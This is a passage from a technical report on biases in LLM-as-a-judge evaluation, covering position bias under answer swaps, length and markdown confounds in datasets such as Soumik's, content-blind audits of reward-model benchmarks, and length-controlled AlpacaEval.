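Presentation order is easier to balance than length or style, because the tester only has to swap the two answers and ask again. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) credit Zheng and colleagues, as well as Peiyi Wang and colleagues in *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* (2023), with the early evidence that a swap can change the verdict. Many testers now use both orders, but they combine the two verdicts in different ways, and their estimates of position bias range from almost nothing to nearly 80%.

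### Why a swap reverses some verdicts

One can treat a judge's preference as the sum of a quality gap *g*, which belongs to the answers, and a slot bonus *b*, which belongs to the first slot. The judge's lean towards the chosen answer is then:

chosen answer first: *g* + *b*

chosen answer second: *g* − *b*

The judge picks the chosen answer when the lean is positive. With a gap of 1 and a bonus of 0.5, the leans are +1.5 and +0.5, so the judge is right in both orders. With a gap of 0.3, they are +0.8 and −0.2, so it picks the first slot both times. A swap therefore reverses the verdict only when the bonus is larger than the gap. (A negative *b* is a bonus for the second slot, and the same rule applies to its size.)

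A single order reveals only the sum of *g* and *b*, so a preference for the answer looks the same as a preference for its slot. With both orders, *g* is half the sum of the two leans and *b* is half their difference. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) applies this to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two verdicts. It estimates the slot bonus of three judges that compared summaries of news articles. In the notation above, *b* was about −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −1.1 for GPT-4o mini and −0.2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so all three leaned towards the second slot.

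If two summaries were equally good and the judge didn't call a tie, the one in the first slot would win about 1% of the time when Claude Haiku judged, 24% with GPT-4o mini and 45% with DeepSeek. For Claude Haiku to pick the summary in the first slot, that summary would have to be so much better that an unbiased judge would pick it 99% of the time. The raw counts fit this estimate. Order affected Claude Haiku's verdict in 908 comparisons. It chose the second slot in both orders in 794 of them, and the first slot in both orders in one.

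### Scoring two verdicts

Suppose three judges each recognise the better answer in 60% of pairs, in either order. In the other 40%, one always picks the answer shown first, one guesses at random each time the pair is shown, and one prefers the worse answer in both orders. The table gives their expected scores.

| Scoring rule | Picks the first slot | Guesses | Prefers the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
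| Chosen answer always first | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| One random order per pair | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Average accuracy over both orders | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Disagreement is a tie, worth half a point | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Right in both orders | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Disagreements left out | 100 | 87.5 | 60 |

Showing each pair once, in a random order, gives the same expected score as averaging over both orders and needs half as many judgments. But the score varies more, because it depends on which pairs happened to get which order. With 500 pairs, the first judge's score would have a standard error of about 1.8 points with one random order and 1.1 with both. You also can't tell from a single order which verdicts depended on the slot.

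Requiring the right verdict in both orders is much stricter. It gives the first and third judges the same score, although the first is never wrong twice on the same pair. It also lowers the expected score from guessing to 25%, and a judge that always picks the first slot gets 0. Leaving out pairs where the two verdicts disagree raises the first judge's score, because those are exactly the pairs it fails.

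Tan and colleagues' strict rule suits JudgeBench because one answer in each pair is objectively right and the other wrong, so a tie can't be correct. Under this rule, a judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would score about 25% rather than 50%, so a score of 40% is better than chance.

Calling a tie makes more sense when the two answers may be equally good. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) calls ties when comparing configurations of one system, where GPT-5.1 wrote all the answers.

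Ties matter on MT-Bench too, because people called a tie in 97 of the 400 comparisons that Soumik took from it. A judge that never calls a tie could agree with those labels at most 76% of the time. On LLMBar, one answer is always better, and Soumik counts a tie as a mistake. The rule can only lower a judge's score there, because it turns some correct verdicts into ties, while wrong verdicts that become ties still count as mistakes.

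If a judge provides probabilities, a tester can average those instead of the verdicts. For example, if the quality gap is 0.4 and the slot bonus is 2, both in log-odds, the judge gives the better answer a 92% chance of winning when it comes first and 17% when it comes second. The two verdicts contradict each other, but the average is 54%, which favours the better answer. In this model, the average is above 50% whenever the gap is positive, however large the bonus, if the bonus is the same size in both orders.

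*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) recommends showing each pair in both orders to typed decision models, which are cheaper than language-model judges but don't explain their verdicts. All eight models it tested had a position bias. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders removes the bias but doubles the cost, which matters less because these models cost about 37 times less than a typical 2026 judge.

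### A dataset repaired for order

Soumik's dataset, the source of the length and markdown scores for Llama 3.3-70B and four other judges, shows how easily presentation order can affect a test of something else. The first version had 225 pairs, and a revision in response to reviewers increased this to 375, partly to address order effects.

| Part | Original pairs | Original order | Change in the revision |
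|---|---|---|---|
| Identical answers | 50 | Makes no difference | None |
| Markdown against plain prose | 50 | Markdown always first | 50 mirrored copies |
| Expanded answers | 50 | Longer answer first in 34 | Scoring by length instead of slot |
| Answers cut short | 25 | Complete answer always first | None |
| Answers from different models | 50 | Gemini always first, Claude second | 100 new pairs in random order |

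In the four parts with 50 original pairs, an unbiased evaluator would give a verdict of a tie. The bias score is again the share of verdicts for one answer (such as the longer one or the one in markdown) minus the share for the other, so it ranges from −1 to +1.

The markdown answer originally always came first, so a judge that simply preferred the first answer would have scored +1 for markdown. Each pair now has a mirrored copy with the prose answer first, so that judge would score 0. The paper's conclusion still gives a range of 0.76 to 0.92 for the markdown preference, which evidently predates the revision. The scores range from 0.10 to 0.76 when both orders are averaged.

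The fall suggests that the first slot had inflated the original scores, but Soumik also reran at least some of the judges. GPT-4o's ties on the same 400 MT-Bench comparisons went from 34 to 14 between the two sets of tables, and the name "GPT-4o" refers to whichever version OpenAI is serving at the time, so the model may have changed between runs. Separate scores for the two orders would show how much of the fall came from order, which the published averages can't show.

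The averages show that the preference for markdown depends on the topic. In math, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown in all 20 verdicts. In creative writing, Claude was neutral and GPT-4o preferred plain prose, with a score of −0.45. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may be more useful in technical answers, so some of the preference may not be a fault.

The human check on these pairs randomised the order from the start. Two annotators produced the 57% figure for markdown. A third volunteer chose "Response 1" for all 30 pairs, apparently without reading them. Soumik excluded these choices, which split 14 for markdown and 16 for prose because the order was random. If markdown had always come first, the volunteer would have appeared to prefer it every time, and including those votes would have raised the human figure to 71%, close to Llama's 73%.

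### The length scores that changed sign

One of the paper's summary claims is still that length bias is negative for all five judges, and its conclusion is that they all prefer concise answers. Both contradict the corrected scores, which range from −0.12 to +0.44 and are positive for three judges.

The older tables, which give negative scores for all five judges, suggest the reason. Soumik had a model expand 50 answers and put the results in the first slot, but 16 of them came out shorter than the originals. Scoring by slot wrongly treats the first answer as the longer one in those 16 pairs. The revision instead checks which answer is longer.

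Comparing the two sets of scores also shows where the length preference comes from. Let *n*₁ be the number of verdicts for the longer answer minus the number for the shorter one in the 34 pairs where the longer answer came first, and *n*₂ the same difference in the other 16. Then:

score by slot = (*n*₁ − *n*₂) / 50

score by length = (*n*₁ + *n*₂) / 50

For Llama, the two scores are −0.20 and +0.44, which gives *n*₁ = 6 and *n*₂ = 16. The last two columns of the table show these differences converted into bias scores for each group.

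| Judge | Markdown | Length, scored by slot | Length, corrected | 34 pairs, longer answer first | 16 pairs, longer answer second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | −0.24 | +0.40 | +0.12 | +1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | −0.36 | +0.24 | −0.09 | +0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.76 | −0.12 | −0.65 | +1.00 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | −0.20 | +0.44 | +0.18 | +1.00 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.21 | +0.31 |

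When the rewrite lengthened the answer, only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama favoured the longer version, and only slightly. The large positive scores come from the 16 pairs in which the model was asked for a longer answer but returned a shorter one. Those rewrites may have left something out, so the judges may have had good reason to prefer the original. The judges may instead have favoured the answer shown second, which was the longer one in all 16 pairs.

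This calculation assumes that the judges gave roughly the same verdicts for both versions of the paper, and the reruns make that uncertain. But if the calculation is even approximately right, the dataset provides much weaker evidence that the judges prefer padded answers than the corrected scores suggest.

Scoring by length corrects the labels but doesn't balance the order. A judge that always picked the first answer would still get a length score of (34 − 16) / 50 = +0.36. It would also get 100% on the 25 pairs that compare a complete answer with a shortened copy, because the complete one always comes first. The five judges scored between 88% and 100% on those pairs. Their choices probably did depend on completeness rather than position, but mirrored copies of the pairs would have made this certain with very little extra work.

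### Why estimates of position bias differ so much

Soumik's position-bias scores of at most 0.04 come from pairs of identical answers, which a judge can call a tie. BayesJudge models a tie as a third option with its own score, alongside the scores for the two answers. If the tie score is high enough, the judge will call a tie even if it favours one position, so the bias won't show up in its verdicts.

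Soumik's MT-Bench results show that the same judges do change their verdicts when the answers differ. Gemini 2.5 Flash called 17 ties in 400 comparisons when it saw one order. Calling a tie whenever the two orders disagreed raised the number to 51. At most 17 of these can be pairs where Flash called a tie both times, so its verdict must have changed in at least 34, or 8.5%. The same calculation gives minimum flip rates of about 8% for Claude Sonnet 4, 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13% for Llama and 17% for GPT-4o. (It assumes that the first of the two calls gave the same verdicts as the single-order run.)

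Another reason is that a bias score and a flip rate measure different things. Suppose a judge never calls a tie, picks the first slot in both orders for a share *f*₁ of the pairs, and picks the second slot in both orders for a share *f*₂. Then:

flip rate = *f*₁ + *f*₂

net lean towards the first slot = *f*₁ − *f*₂

If a judge picks the first answer in both orders for 12% of pairs and the second answer in both orders for another 12%, it has a flip rate of 24% but no net lean towards either position. GPT-5.4 came close to this in *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compared chatbot answers containing the same advertisement in different places. When asked which version it preferred overall, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict after a swap in 13% of pairs when the advertisement had a "sponsored" label and 23% when it didn't. In both conditions, it chose the version shown first in 49%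 of its decided verdicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped in 28% and 33% of pairs and leaned clearly towards the second position, choosing the version shown first 37% and 35% of the time.

Across eight judges and six questions, Ai and colleagues found an average flip rate of 31%. They also count a change between a tie and a preference as a flip, so a judge's use of ties can raise or lower its rate. Asked which version better preserved the usefulness of the unlabelled answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro called a tie 91% of the time and flipped in 12% of pairs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro called a tie 38% of the time and flipped in 56%.

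*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures lean on MT-Bench as the distance between the first slot's share of wins and 50%. It was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. This distance is half the net lean defined above, so if ties were rare, Flash must have flipped in at least 25% of pairs and Qwen in at least 38%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's tiny lean is compatible with almost any flip rate. Soumik's results for Flash on the same benchmark imply a flip rate of at most 13%, so the prompt or the choice of comparisons must also affect the flip rate.

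### Randomness and close pairs

Some flips come from randomness rather than order. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a judge may change its verdict on a close pair even when the order stays the same. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports that 2026 judges repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts, which suggests that randomness alone can produce flip rates of 2% to 9%, and probably higher rates on close pairs.

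If order had no effect, the two verdicts on a pair would be independent draws from the same distribution. With three possible verdicts, such draws differ at most two thirds of the time on average. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found inconsistent verdicts in 76.2% of 1,120 pairs for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Randomness alone can't explain Llama's rate, which is above two thirds, so that model must have had a slot preference. Noise could in principle explain the other two rates, although that much noise seems unlikely.

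Randomness alone can produce a flip rate of at most 50% if one counts only pairs where the judge picks opposite answers in the two orders. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses that definition and reports 78.7% for GPT-4o mini on one dataset and 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on another. The first figure is clear evidence of a slot preference, and the second is only slightly above what randomness could produce. To separate slot preference from randomness for most judges, one can repeat some pairs in the same order, measure how often the judge's choice changes, and subtract that rate from the flip rate.

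How close the two answers are also affects how often a judge gives the same verdict in both orders, as the slot-bonus model predicts. Brocai and Becker had judges compare school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. The table shows how often three judges gave the same verdict in both orders for all pairs, for the quarter of pairs closest together in the teachers' ranking, and for the quarter furthest apart.

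| Judge | All pairs | Closest quarter | Furthest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80% | 66% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% |

Feng and colleagues found the same pattern with chatbot answers. Judges were roughly three times as inconsistent when all the answers came from one model as when they came from six models of varying strength. Human annotators were inconsistent too, in 33% of comparisons on the difficult set. The pairs in *LLMAdBench* differ in little besides the position of an advertisement, so high flip rates are to be expected there.

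Even the direction of the bias can change. In one experiment, when GPT-5.4 mini contradicted itself, it favoured the first slot 97% of the time on the school texts but only 3% of the time on student essays. GPT-4o mini leaned towards the second slot in the BayesJudge experiment, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that the first answer won the majority of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. A tester therefore can't measure a judge's position bias on one dataset and use that figure to correct its results on another. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found no position bias in any of the 2026 language-model judges it tested, but a tester can't assume that result will hold on other datasets either.

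### When balancing improves agreement with people

Removing position bias makes a test fairer, but it doesn't necessarily bring a judge's verdicts much closer to people's. On MT-Bench, showing each pair in both orders and counting it as a tie when the two verdicts disagreed raised agreement with the human labels by 4.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for Llama (3.0 points), GPT-4o (2.0) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.8) were small enough to be chance. For Flash, the rule corrected 31 verdicts and made 12 correct ones wrong. Since the rule only turns verdicts into ties, the corrected ones must be mostly pairs that people had also called ties. This suggests that when a judge's verdict changes with the order, the two answers are often about equally good.

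Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found a similar limit when judges graded one text at a time by choosing from a list of described scores. There was no second answer to swap, but the order of the scores still affected their choices. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last score in the list 31% of the time and the first 12% of the time, when an unbiased judge would choose each 20% of the time.

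Xu and colleagues then averaged ten grades per text, either keeping the list of scores in a fixed order or varying it so that every score appeared equally often in every position. Balancing the order improved the correlation with human grades in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset and never made it detectably worse. The improvement was mainly in strongly biased judges. GPT-OSS-20B's correlation rose by about 0.08 on both datasets, while that of GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no bias, rose by about 0.02. Random orders worked about as well as exactly balanced ones, and using three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement from using ten.

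Brocai and Becker go further and argue that flip rates are a poor guide to a judge's usefulness. Gemma 3 4B changed its choice on 78% of the school-text pairs when the order was swapped, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4 nano changed its choice on only 22%, and its correlation was barely higher, at 0.69. Mistakes on close pairs have little effect on a ranking because they mostly swap neighbours and tend to cancel out over many comparisons. Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the pairs furthest apart, but only 0.25 with consistency on the closest pairs.

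That argument holds for rankings but not for accuracy on test pairs. A close pair counts as much toward accuracy as an easy one, and position bias doesn't cancel out if the chosen answer usually sits in the slot the judge favors. Benchmarks of difficult pairs, where the quality gap is small, therefore most need both orders.

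## Testing a benchmark with a predictor that never reads the content

Researchers found most of the confounds described so far by checking features they already suspected, such as length, refusals or presentation order. With a content-blind predictor, they don't have to suspect a feature first, because the predictor learns from the benchmark's own labels which surface features go with the better answer, much as the hypothesis-only classifiers did in natural language inference. Chen and colleagues tested five public datasets this way. Some of their conclusions don't follow from their figures, but the figures are useful.

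### How the audit works

The audit uses three predictors and reports the result of whichever does best. The first uses only the number of words in an answer. The second uses ten numerical features, including counts of line breaks and punctuation marks, the share of digits and capitals, and how often the answer uses hedges like "may" or sweeping words like "never". The third uses the strings of three to five characters that occur in the answer. None of them uses the prompt. Chen and colleagues left the classifiers' settings untuned so that the result wouldn't depend on how hard the auditors tried.

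"Content-blind" is a slight exaggeration for the character predictor. "Sorry" has five letters, for example, so this predictor could learn to recognise refusals.

Each predictor trains on four fifths of the data and predicts the labels of the remaining fifth, and this repeats until every item has a prediction. All items from one source stay in the same fifth. Otherwise a predictor could train on one version of an RM-Bench answer and predict the label of another version by matching the wording.

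As a control, Chen and colleagues shuffled the labels and trained the predictors again. Shuffled labels contain nothing to learn, so a good score would reveal a fault in the procedure. They measured success with kappa:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

When two labels are equally common, kappa equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so 50% accuracy gives 0 and 75% gives 0.5. In the tests on pairs, shuffled labels never gave a kappa above 0.026.

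To say how much a benchmark can reveal about an evaluator, Chen and colleagues define its validation power:

validation power = human ceiling − best content-blind score

The human ceiling is how well people reproduce the labels. If validation power is close to zero, even an evaluator that matches every label people can agree on may be relying only on surface features.

The audit reports content-blind scores but not the human ceilings this formula also needs. For MT-Bench, the ceiling can be roughly estimated from Zheng and colleagues' finding that people agreed with each other a little over 80% of the time. The best content-blind score is 67.4%, which leaves about 13 points. RewardBench's labels are meant to be checkable, so its ceiling may be close to 100%, which would leave about 38 points above its content-blind score of 62.4%. The two content-blind scores are only 5 points apart, so most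 of the difference in validation power comes from the ceilings.

### One answer at a time, or two

Chen and colleagues tested the predictors on single answers and on pairs, randomising the order within each pair. HelpSteer2 has only ratings of single answers, so it has no pairs. The last row is for a corpus of scientific text, built by some of the same researchers, where each text's label depends only on how it was generated.

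| Dataset | Kappa, single answers | Kappa, pairs | Accuracy, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.303 | 0.249 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.200 | 0.248 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 0.221 | 0.095 | 54.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.068 | – | – |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 0.300 | 0.348 | 67.4% |
| Corpus labelled by generation | 0.993 | 0.993 | 99.6% |

If a judge sees both answers, the predictor should too, because some cues appear only when the answers are compared. Suppose the answers in a benchmark range from 50 to 1,000 words, and the chosen answer is always ten words shorter than the rejected one. The length of a single answer barely predicts its label, but picking the shorter answer is right every time.

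A predictor that never reads the content seems to do about equally well on MT-Bench's single answers and its pairs, with kappas of 0.300 and 0.348. Chen and colleagues offer MT-Bench as a real example of a contrast between the two, but they compare a kappa for single answers (0.30) with an accuracy for pairs (67.4%). The two tests also don't cover quite the same data. The single-answer test has 6,710 answers, enough for 3,355 pairs, but the paired test has only 2,575 pairs, probably because it leaves out ties.

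For RewardBench and RM-Bench, the single-answer predictor did better than the paired one. This should not happen with the best available predictors, because a single-answer predictor can always be used on pairs. It labels each answer separately and picks the one labeled "chosen", or picks at random if both get the same label. Each correct label adds half a point on average, so its accuracy on pairs equals its accuracy on single answers.

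The audit used equal numbers of chosen and rejected answers for each benchmark, so the kappas convert directly to accuracies. RewardBench's 0.303 corresponds to 65%, and RM-Bench's 0.221 to 61%. A content-blind predictor can therefore get about 61% of the RM-Bench pairs right, more than the paired predictor's 54.7%. The paired predictor must have lost some information, perhaps in how it combined the two answers.

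### What the scores mean for an evaluator

The predictor trains on the benchmark's labels, which an evaluator normally doesn't. An evaluator with a fixed preference for short answers, for example, gains only where the labels also favor short answers. Chen and colleagues also trained predictors on one dataset and tested them on another, though the labels allowed this for only two of the 20 combinations. Kappa was 0.157 and 0.109, so most of the cues were evidently specific to one dataset. However, a more powerful predictor might find cues that these three missed. The 62.4% is therefore neither the amount that evaluators actually gain from surface features nor the most they could gain.

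It does allow a useful calculation. If the predictor is right on a share *b* of the pairs and an evaluator on a share *s*, the evaluator must be right on at least this share of the pairs that the predictor gets wrong:

1 − (1 − *s*) / (1 − *b*)

An evaluator's accuracy on the pairs where surface cues point the wrong way is lowest when all of its mistakes fall on those pairs. In *Reliability without Validity*, which tested 21 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.6% on RewardBench and Qwen 3 8B scored 82.9%. With *b* at 62.4%, Gemini must have been right on at least 88% of these pairs, and Qwen on at least 54%. A leak of this size therefore leaves much more doubt about a middling score than about a very high one.

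(That study had to randomise the order of the answers, because the standard loader for prompted judges puts every chosen answer first.)

### Are RewardBench's better answers shorter?

In Chen and colleagues' own figures, the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one in 40.3% of RewardBench pairs. This contradicts their claim that RewardBench required chosen answers to be no longer than rejected ones, which they say reversed the length cue instead of removing it.

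Lambert and colleagues describe controlling length only in the 95 pairs of the Length subset, for which they chose two models whose answers have similar average lengths. If chosen answers tend to be shorter across the benchmark, the human-written math solutions and the refusals are a more likely cause than a faulty length control.

The claim that preferring the shorter answer is right in 59.7% of pairs is also doubtful. The two percentages add up to exactly 100, so the audit seems to have counted pairs of equal length as successes for the shorter answer. RewardBench probably has many such ties, because 984 of its 2,985 pairs compare programs that often differ by only one or two tokens. Replacing one variable with another, for example, doesn't change the word count.

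If a share *t* of the pairs are ties and the rule guesses at random on them, its accuracy is 59.7% − *t*/2. That falls to 50% when *t* is 19.4%, or about 579 pairs. If more than about three fifths of the code pairs have equal lengths, preferring the *longer* answer is the better rule. The published figures therefore don't show whether favoring shorter or longer answers works better overall.

The 62.4% doesn't depend on that claim, and faults described earlier in the report could explain nearly all of it. Suppose a predictor always prefers refusals in the safety pairs, recognises the human-written solution in every math pair, and guesses in the rest:

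(490 + 447 + ½ × 1,798) / 2,985 = 61.5%

This shows that an average of 62.4% could come from a severe leak in the math pairs and none in the code pairs. It doesn't prove that the audit's predictors used those cues, since Chen and colleagues give no breakdown by section. An audit of a benchmark with several sections should report results for each section separately.

### RM-Bench without its crossed pairs

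Chen and colleagues recommend RM-Bench's design because it has the lowest paired score, but they seem to have tested only part of that design. The full grid of styles gives nine pairs for each of the 1,327 prompts, or 11,943 in total. The audit has 3,981 pairs, or three per prompt, and their 7,962 answers are exactly enough to use each of a prompt's six answers once.

The obvious way to get the 54.7% is to pair answers of the same style. If the audit did that, its result shows that right and wrong answers look much alike when their style is matched. It doesn't show what crossing the styles adds, because the audit would have left out every pair in which the styles differ. Nandakishore's result is better evidence of what crossing adds, since always picking the longer answer scored 46.8% on RM-Bench.

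The 61% accuracy implied by the single-answer test suggests that some cue remains even with matched styles, and the safety section is a plausible source. GPT-4o's refusals of harmless requests had to begin with a fixed apology, and a different model wrote the harmful answers. If the predictor guessed at random in chat, math and code, it would need to be right on 83% of the safety pairs to reach 61% overall. A classifier that can recognise stock phrases seems capable of that.

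### How RewardBench 2 was built

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 mostly from new prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions from real users. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, with answers from 20 models as well as some human-written ones. Its builders produced the wrong answers differently in each domain:

| Domain | Prompts | How the wrong answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors, some natural and some made on instruction |
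| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | 183 | They reach the wrong result |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that the chosen answer at least partly declines |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly altered version of the prompt |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, while several other answers are equally right |

Malik and colleagues don't describe any step to match the lengths of right and wrong answers. In the instruction-following domain, they do take all four answers to a prompt from the same model. If the answers came from different models, an otherwise good answer that broke the prompt's instruction might be compared with a poor one that followed it, and it would be unclear which was better.

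For the factual questions, GPT-4o first sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and Malik and colleagues dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. They also compared natural errors with errors that a model was instructed to make. Reward models were worse at detecting the natural errors, but there were too few of these to fill the domain, so the benchmark contains both kinds. The instructed errors may be more blatant, or the instruction may change the writing in other ways that a reward model can detect.

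The safety items alone could account for most of the audit's 62.4%. Each has three wrong answers, which gives 1,350 of the 5,926 pairs, and in all of them the chosen answer is the one that declines. A predictor that recognised every refusal and guessed elsewhere would score

(1,350 + ½ × 4,576) / 5,926 = 61.4%

RewardBench 2 weights its six domains equally, so a preference for refusals that raised the safety score from the 25% expected from guessing to 100% would add 12.5 points to the overall score.

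### Two readings of the MT-Bench result

Chen and colleagues expected labels to leak most when they depend on how the text was generated. The corpus in the last row of the table fits this expectation. Its preferred texts fall within a narrow range of lengths, and the predictor gets 99.6% of the corpus's pairs right. But MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes, leaks more than any other public set with paired results. Chen and colleagues leave open whether their theory is incomplete or people largely prefer longer answers.

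One possible explanation is that the answers' style reveals which model wrote them. MT-Bench compares models of different strengths, and each model has its own writing habits. A predictor can learn to recognise a strong model's style and predict that its answer will win, even if people voted for the content. Keeping all the answers to one question in the same fifth of the data doesn't prevent this, because the same models answer the questions in the other fifths.

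The other reading is that people do choose answers for their surface features. If so, formatting seems a more likely reason than length. In the rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people strongly preferred structured answers but tended to prefer shorter answers over longer ones. A longer answer in MT-Bench may also contain more information, in which case people are voting for its quality rather than its length.

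If the benchmark is leaky, a judge that responds to style gets undeserved credit, whereas if people vote for style, a judge that ignores it loses points for disagreeing with them. One way to tell these two readings apart is to train the predictor on answers from some models and test it on answers from others. A predictor that only recognises which model wrote an answer should then do much worse, while one that has learned a general human preference should do about as well as before.

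Either way, judges do much better than the predictor. The 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* matched 79% to 85% of the human votes that weren't ties. By the formula above, the best judge must have been right on at least 54% of the pairs the predictor got wrong, though the two studies used slightly different sets of votes.

The judges' kappas on MT-Bench run from 0.376 to 0.511, but these figures appear to include ties as a third possible label, whereas the predictor's kappa of 0.348 doesn't. On untied votes alone, the judges' kappas would be about 0.58 to 0.70, so comparing the unadjusted figures would make the judges look much closer to the predictor.

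### Can judges ignore length if the labels don't?

*Reliability without Validity* also reports almost no verbosity bias on MT-Bench. For each judge, it calculates the correlation between the answers' length difference and the judge's verdict. The largest value is 0.0103, for GPT-4o mini. Chen and colleagues see no conflict between this finding and their own results, because a judge could ignore length even on a dataset where length predicts every label.

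The near-zero correlations are surprising. If longer answers tend to win the human vote on MT-Bench, a judge whose choices match most of those votes should also tend to pick longer answers, even if it evaluates only content. Some positive correlation would therefore be normal for a good judge.

One possible explanation is how the study combined the two presentation orders. Suppose answer A has 300 words, answer B has 100, and the judge always picks the longer one. With A first, the length difference is +200 and the judge picks the first answer, which counts as +1. With B first, the judge picks the second answer, which counts as −1. If the study recalculated the length difference as −200 for the second order, both orders show the same preference for length. If it kept the difference at +200, the two orders cancel and the correlation is close to zero, however strongly the judge prefers long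 answers.

The study's description doesn't specify which calculation it used, but the correlations look suspiciously small. With 2,391 comparisons, unrelated quantities typically show correlations of about 0.02 by chance, and all 21 judges had correlations of roughly half that or less. The judges' verdicts overlap heavily, so these are not 21 independent results, but cancellation would produce this pattern.

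The study warns against concluding that verbosity bias has disappeared, since it used only one prompt and one measure. Padded answers test for this bias more directly, and several judges in the experiments by Soumik and by Li and colleagues favoured them.

### Longer answers in Long-form RewardBench

Length is even harder to separate from quality when users want a long answer. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, built a benchmark for such answers and published their average lengths in tokens:

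| Task | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen longer by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 1,463 | 1,013 | 44% |
| Answering from retrieved documents | 995 | 640 | 55% |
| Chat | 2,286 | 1,719 | 33% |
| Writing | 2,779 | 2,090 | 33% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 6,182 | 5,878 | 5% |

The gap is smallest in mathematics, where the label depends on whether the solution is correct. In the other four tasks, language models supplied the labels. GPT-4o wrote scoring criteria for each prompt and graded the answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked that the chosen answer was better than each of three rejected ones. If these models favoured long answers, the labels will be biased towards them too. Many of the chosen answers also come from large commercial models, while most of the rejected ones come from smaller models.

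Huang and colleagues argue that the gap isn't necessarily a verbosity bias, because detail matters in long answers and longer ones often contain more useful information. They may well be right, and cutting every answer to the same length would remove some of the quality the benchmark is meant to measure. But an evaluator could get part of its score by preferring length. The averages don't show how large that part is, because they don't include how often the chosen answer is the longest of the four. Scoring the rule "pick the longest answer" would measure it directly and require no new labels.

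## Correcting for length after judging: length-controlled AlpacaEval

Statistical adjustment subtracts the effect of length from the results without changing the answers. The best-known example is length-controlled AlpacaEval, which ranks language models rather than evaluators.

AlpacaEval now compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge. The win rate is the average probability the judge gives that the model's answer is better. AlpacaEval's builders randomised the order of the answers but did not control length, because people had also tended to prefer longer answers, and this left the ranking easy to game. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%.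 When they told it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%.

### The regression

Dubois and colleagues ask what the win rate would be if the model's answers had the same length as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression with three terms:

log-odds of winning = (*θ*ₘ − *θ*ᵦ) + *φ* × tanh(*d* / *s*) + (*ψ*ₘ − *ψ*ᵦ) × *γ*

The first term is the difference in general quality between the model (*m*) and the baseline (*b*). In the second, *d* is the model's answer length minus the baseline's, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and *φ* is the strength of the length effect for this model. The tanh function flattens out, so going from one standard deviation to two adds much less than going from zero to one. The third term accounts for how easy or hard each instruction is for the baseline (*γ*), which affects some models more than others (*ψ*).

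Length-controlled AlpacaEval estimates *γ* once, from all the models together, and the other parameters separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, it sets the length term to zero, converts the remaining log-odds to probabilities and averages them.

Suppose a model has a quality term of −0.4 and *φ* = 1. The table shows three of its instructions.

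| Length difference (*d* / *s*) | Length term | Instruction term | Win probability | With the length term at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.96 | +0.5 | 74.3% | 52.5% |
| +1 | 0.76 | 0 | 58.9% | 40.1% |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| Average | | | 54.1% | 40.5% |

The model seems to beat the baseline, but only because its answers are longer.

### Effects on the ranking

The correction narrows the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The improvement is less obvious for weaker models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 ranged from 9.4% when concise to 23.2% when verbose, and its corrected scores still range from 21.6% to 33.8%. GPT-3.5's range widened slightly, from 5.4 points to 6.2. Dubois and colleagues report that the spread across the three prompts fell from 25% to 10%, but they divide the spread by the average score, which the correction raised for most of these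 models. The remaining gap isn't necessarily bias, since a model told to be concise may leave out something useful.

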